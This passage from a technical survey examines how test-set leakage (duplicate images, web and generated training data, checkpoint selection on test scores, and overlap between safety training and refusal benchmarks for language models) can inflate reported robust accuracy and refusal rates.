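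These figures measure clean accuracy, because the study did not include attacks. The counts still limit how much the duplicates could add to robust accuracy. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100, the best results at the time on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. If the CIFAR-10 model classified all 286 duplicated images correctly under attack, its accuracy on the other 9,714 would be 69.8%, so the duplicates would have added 0.9 points. The same calculation for CIFAR-100 gives 5.6 points. The real effects are probably smaller, since a model that resists attacks on a training image may not resist them on a slightly different version of it.

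### Searching larger collections

Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, extended the search to seven collections. They used CLIP to turn each image into features and looked for pairs with high cosine similarity. They classed a pair as "hard" leakage (identical images) if the similarity was at least 0.98, and as "soft" leakage (nearly identical images) if it was between 0.95 and 0.98.

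To check these thresholds, they cropped, rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered 5,000 photographs and searched for the originals. False matches were extremely rare, but the search matched only 8% of the altered copies at a threshold of 0.98 and 16% at 0.95. The true overlap is therefore probably higher than the reported rates.

They also distinguish overlap within a dataset from overlap between datasets, and images that leak alone from images that leak with their labels. Every dataset they examined had some overlap between its own training and test images. The highest rates between datasets involved LAION, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images. It contained copies of 10.67% of the test images in OpenImages, 4.64% of those in ImageNet and 1.81% of those in Flickr30k.

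The table shows how soft leakage affected accuracy on ImageNet's validation images, which researchers commonly use for testing. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, was trained on LAION, and ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet's training images.

| Model | Leaked images | Accuracy on leaked images | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | all | 67.7% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-50 | same label in training | 96.1% | 81.0% |
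| ResNet-50 | different label in training | 31.0% | 81.0% |

OpenCLIP was 14 points more accurate on the leaked images, but these made up less than 5% of the test set, so they raised its overall accuracy by only 0.6 points. Some of the 14-point difference may arise because photographs that circulate widely on the web are easier to classify.

Leakage could even lower ResNet-50's score. Of the 789 identical images, 778 had different labels in training and validation, and the network got most of them wrong. Without the identical images, its accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.2%. Ramos and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised the training labels. Ambiguity alone does not explain why it classified all 11 images with matching labels correctly, although some of the identical images may be ambiguous, such as a photograph that shows two of the objects on ImageNet's list.

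*Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports that near-duplicates barely affected its results. This is compatible with the findings above, because a large effect on a few images changes the overall average very little. But the share of duplicates can be larger, and Ramos and colleagues cite CLIP's developers, who found overlaps of up to 21.5% between its training data and test datasets. The CLIP defences in the previous section build on this kind of model, so some of their accuracy on clean images may come from test images that were in the training data.

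### The effect of different kinds of leak

Whether leakage matters also depends on what information leaks. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured this in a controlled benchmark of eight tabular datasets, three model types and five ways of introducing leakage. Each of the 600 comparisons pairs a model with leakage and one without, using the same training-test split.

The score is ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

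| What leaks | Change in ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Test labels, through the average outcome of each category | +2.42 |
| Test labels, through the choice of features | +1.93 |
| Copies of 20% of the test cases, with their labels | +1.52 |
| Test features, through rescaling | −0.01 |
| Test features, through filling in missing values | −0.11 |

The first row concerns a common technique that replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome of its members. If the average includes a test case, it reveals part of that case's label. In a separate test with logistic regression, the inflation was 5.87 points when categories had about two members and 0.61 points when they had 50.

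Copies of test cases raised the score of random forests by 2.55 points but that of logistic regression by only 0.65. A random forest can memorise a single case more easily because it can treat that case as an exception.

Sharma did not study images or attacks, so the sizes of these effects do not carry over to robust accuracy. Even their ranking may be different. Leaks without labels had almost no effect in this benchmark, but the memory wrapper from the proof section becomes perfectly robust using only unlabelled test inputs. One reason for the difference is that rescaling reveals only averages over the data, whereas the wrapper stores every input. Another is that the wrapper uses stored inputs to undo an attack's changes, and this benchmark had no attacks.

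### Extra images from the web

Adversarial training benefits greatly from more data. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) therefore added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10's training set in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They used self-training, as in the graph experiments, but pseudo-labelled new images rather than test images.

The extra images came from Tiny Images, which contains CIFAR-10's entire test set. Without a screen, the test images themselves could have entered training. Carmon and colleagues proceeded as follows:

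1. They trained a classifier to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes and to separate CIFAR-10 images from other Tiny Images pictures.
2. They removed every picture within a straight-line distance of 2000/255, or about 7.8, of any CIFAR-10 test image.
3. From the remaining 65.8 million pictures, they selected the 50,000 that the classifier assigned to each class with the most confidence.

The limit of 7.8 is generous, because it allows a typical difference of 36 brightness levels out of 255 in every pixel value. The screen removed about 13.5 million pictures, or 1,350 for each test image, and most of these cannot have been copies. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) used a narrower rule that also considered how similar two pictures look to people, and removed only 24,000.

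Screening by pixel distance can also miss copies of test images, because a mirrored or shifted copy can be far from the original pixel by pixel. Training normally includes random mirroring and cropping, which could turn such a copy back into something close to the test image. The features that Barz and Denzler used are better suited to finding these copies.

The model trained with extra images had 62.5% robust accuracy, compared with 55.4% for TRADES, a well-known variant of adversarial training that did not use them. For leakage alone to explain this difference, about 1,600 of the 10,000 test images would need copies that passed the screen, and the model would have to classify all of those test images correctly under attack. Leakage on that scale is unlikely after such a broad screen, so most of the gain is probably genuine.

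In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) removed duplicates of test images from Tiny Images and selected a new set of 500,000 pictures. Training with this set gave robust accuracy 0.71 points higher than training with the set of Carmon and colleagues. The difference does not directly measure leakage, because both sets had been screened for such duplicates and the selection of pictures also differed. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) also removed the CIFAR-10 test images from CINIC-10, a larger collection that includes them.

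A small leak remained in the work of Carmon and colleagues. The accuracy of their selection classifier began to decline late in training, so they used an earlier version, chosen partly using CIFAR-10 test images. The test set therefore had some influence on which pictures entered the training data, though probably little, since the test images only helped to choose between versions of the classifier.

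### Images from generators

In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) replaced web images with the output of generators trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. An ordinary classifier supplied the pseudo-labels. With 100 million images from a diffusion model, which produces pictures by gradually removing noise, robust accuracy reached 66.10%, compared with 57.14% for the best earlier result without external data.

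Wang and colleagues used a newer diffusion model that generates images of a requested class. For their smaller experiments, they generated 5 million images and kept the 20% in each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. They used larger sets without selection, including the 50 million images used to reach their result of 70.69%. The selection step removes unsuitable images but does not compare the generated images with the test set.

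Generated images don't need to be compared with the test images if the generator was trained only on the training set. Its output then depends only on the training images and random numbers, so it can't contain information about a particular test image that the training set lacks. Among millions of generated images, some could closely resemble test images, but such a match is a coincidence. It is equally likely for any new photograph of the same kind, so it doesn't make the test unrepresentative.

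The argument has an exception because the training set contains near-duplicates of test images. A generator that memorises one of these can reproduce it many times with small variations. The classifier already trains on the original image, but the repetition could make it more robust on that image and on its near-duplicate in the test set. On CIFAR-10, the limit of about 0.9 points for the known duplicates would still apply.

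Gowal and colleagues checked whether their generators copied the training set. They took 10,000 generated images and determined whether each one's closest neighbour, in the feature space of an image-recognition network, was a training image, a test image or another generated image.

| Source of images | Closest to a training image | Closest to a test image | Closest to another image from the same source |
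|---|---|---|---|
| Blends of two training images | 90.3% | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.1% | 27.2% | 44.7% |
| Diffusion model | 29.3% | 29.2% | 41.5% |

The blends' nearest neighbours were far more often in the training set than in the test set, which is the pattern near-copying produces. The diffusion model's images were about equally likely to be closest to a training image or a test image. Gowal and colleagues consider this desirable because it suggests that the generator produces new images of the same kind as the data. They interpret StyleGAN2's slightly larger difference between the two sets as a sign of some memorisation. The check does not identify individual duplicates, because an image's closest neighbour may still look very different from it.

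If a generator was trained on data beyond the classifier's training set, researchers need to search that data for test images. TinyImageNet is a smaller dataset whose images come from ImageNet, and both research groups also used generators trained on ImageNet to produce extra data for it. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, robust accuracy was 23.40% with a generator trained only on TinyImageNet's training set and 31.30% with one trained on ImageNet. The ImageNet generator had learned from many more photographs, which could explain the difference, but leakage could also have contributed if ImageNet's training set includes any of TinyImageNet's test images.

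### Choosing a checkpoint on the test set

Even when the training data contain no test images, the test set can affect which model researchers report. During training, they save many versions of a model, called checkpoints. In ordinary training, the last checkpoint is usually among the best. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this is not true of adversarial training, where robust accuracy peaks and then falls on test images while it continues to improve on training images.

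Robust accuracy fell from a peak of 56.8% to 48.6% by the end of training on CIFAR-10, from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100, and from 37.3% to an average of 14.5% on ImageNet. The model increasingly fits its training images in a way that does not help it classify new ones.

The choice of checkpoint therefore matters a great deal, and choosing the one with the highest test score biases that score upward. Each score depends partly on which images happen to be in the test set, so the highest one probably reflects chance as well as quality, and that checkpoint's accuracy on new images will tend to be a little lower.

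The remedy is to hold some training images back as a validation set and choose the checkpoint that is most robust on those. Rice and colleagues found that the checkpoint chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint on the test set itself. Choosing on test data therefore inflated the score by only 0.2 points in this experiment. A likely reason for the small bias is that all the checkpoints are tested on the same images, so much of the luck is common to all of them. Most of the benefit of stopping early also applies to new images, so the fall of 8 points after the peak does not measure inflation.

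A larger error arises when researchers use test scores to choose a checkpoint for their own method but not for its competitors. Rice and colleagues found that the published robust accuracy of TRADES, 56.6%, depended on choosing an earlier checkpoint by its test score. Ordinary adversarial training reached 48.6% at its last checkpoint, but 56.8% when its checkpoint was chosen in the same way. They argue that early stopping alone can match virtually all the improvements that newer methods had reported at the time.

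Some researchers held out images before this study. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) set aside 10,000 training images for validation, and Gowal and colleagues later used 1,024. With 1,024 images, a robust accuracy of about 60% has a sampling error of roughly 1.5 points, so researchers can detect a decline of 8 points but can't separate two similar checkpoints.

Generated data have since made the choice of checkpoint less important. Wang and colleagues trained the same network with different numbers of generated images and used a validation set to pick the best checkpoint from each run. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

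| Generated images | Best checkpoint on validation images | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |

With 500,000 or more generated images, the last checkpoint is about as good as the best one, so choosing a checkpoint on the test set could hardly improve the score.

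A validation set protects only the choices that researchers make with it. Wang and colleagues chose checkpoints on validation images, but their published comparisons of other settings use test accuracy. For example, they tried seven values of a setting that balances accuracy against robustness and kept the one with the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Across five runs with identical settings, robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.12 points. If the setting had no effect, picking the highest of seven runs would raise the reported score by about 0.16 points on average. This is negligible next to an improvement of more than 4 points, but it could change the ranking of two nearly equal models.

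### Overlap in tests of refusals

Language models can have a similar problem. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests using examples paired with suitable responses, and then measure how often they refuse the requests in a public benchmark. If the training examples include requests from the benchmark, a model may have learned to refuse those particular requests without learning to refuse others of the same kind.

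Suppose a benchmark contains 200 harmful requests, 40 of which also appear in safety training. If the model refuses all 40 and 75% of the other 160, its score is 80%, although 75% is the better estimate for new requests. As in the image tests, the size of the error depends on what share of the test examples were in the training data and how much better the model does on them than on new ones.

Benchmark requests can enter a language model's training data through web text or through safety-training examples. Ramos and colleagues point out that the web text used to train language models often includes parts of benchmarks. A copy on a web page may contain only the request, whereas a safety-training example also contains the desired response, like an image that leaks with its label. Sharma's results suggest that leaking the response as well could inflate scores more, but they do not cover language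 models.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced a method for interrupting harmful outputs and tested it on the HarmBench benchmark. The training data included artificial harmful requests, and the researchers removed those whose wording was too similar to requests in HarmBench to limit overlap with the test data.

A filter of this kind finds copies and light edits but may miss translations and paraphrases. A stricter filter could compare meanings, but it might remove whole subjects from the training data. The benchmark would then test whether refusals extend to subjects the model has never learned to refuse. That is also useful to know, but it is a harder test than most developers intend, because a deployed model would have safety training on those subjects.

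A filter also doesn't measure how much the overlap would have raised the score. Researchers could measure this by adapting the comparison between groups P and Q from the graph experiments. One model would train on some of the benchmark's requests, and the other on different requests about the same subjects. Testing both models with and without attacks would separate the effect on robustness from the effect on ordinary refusals.
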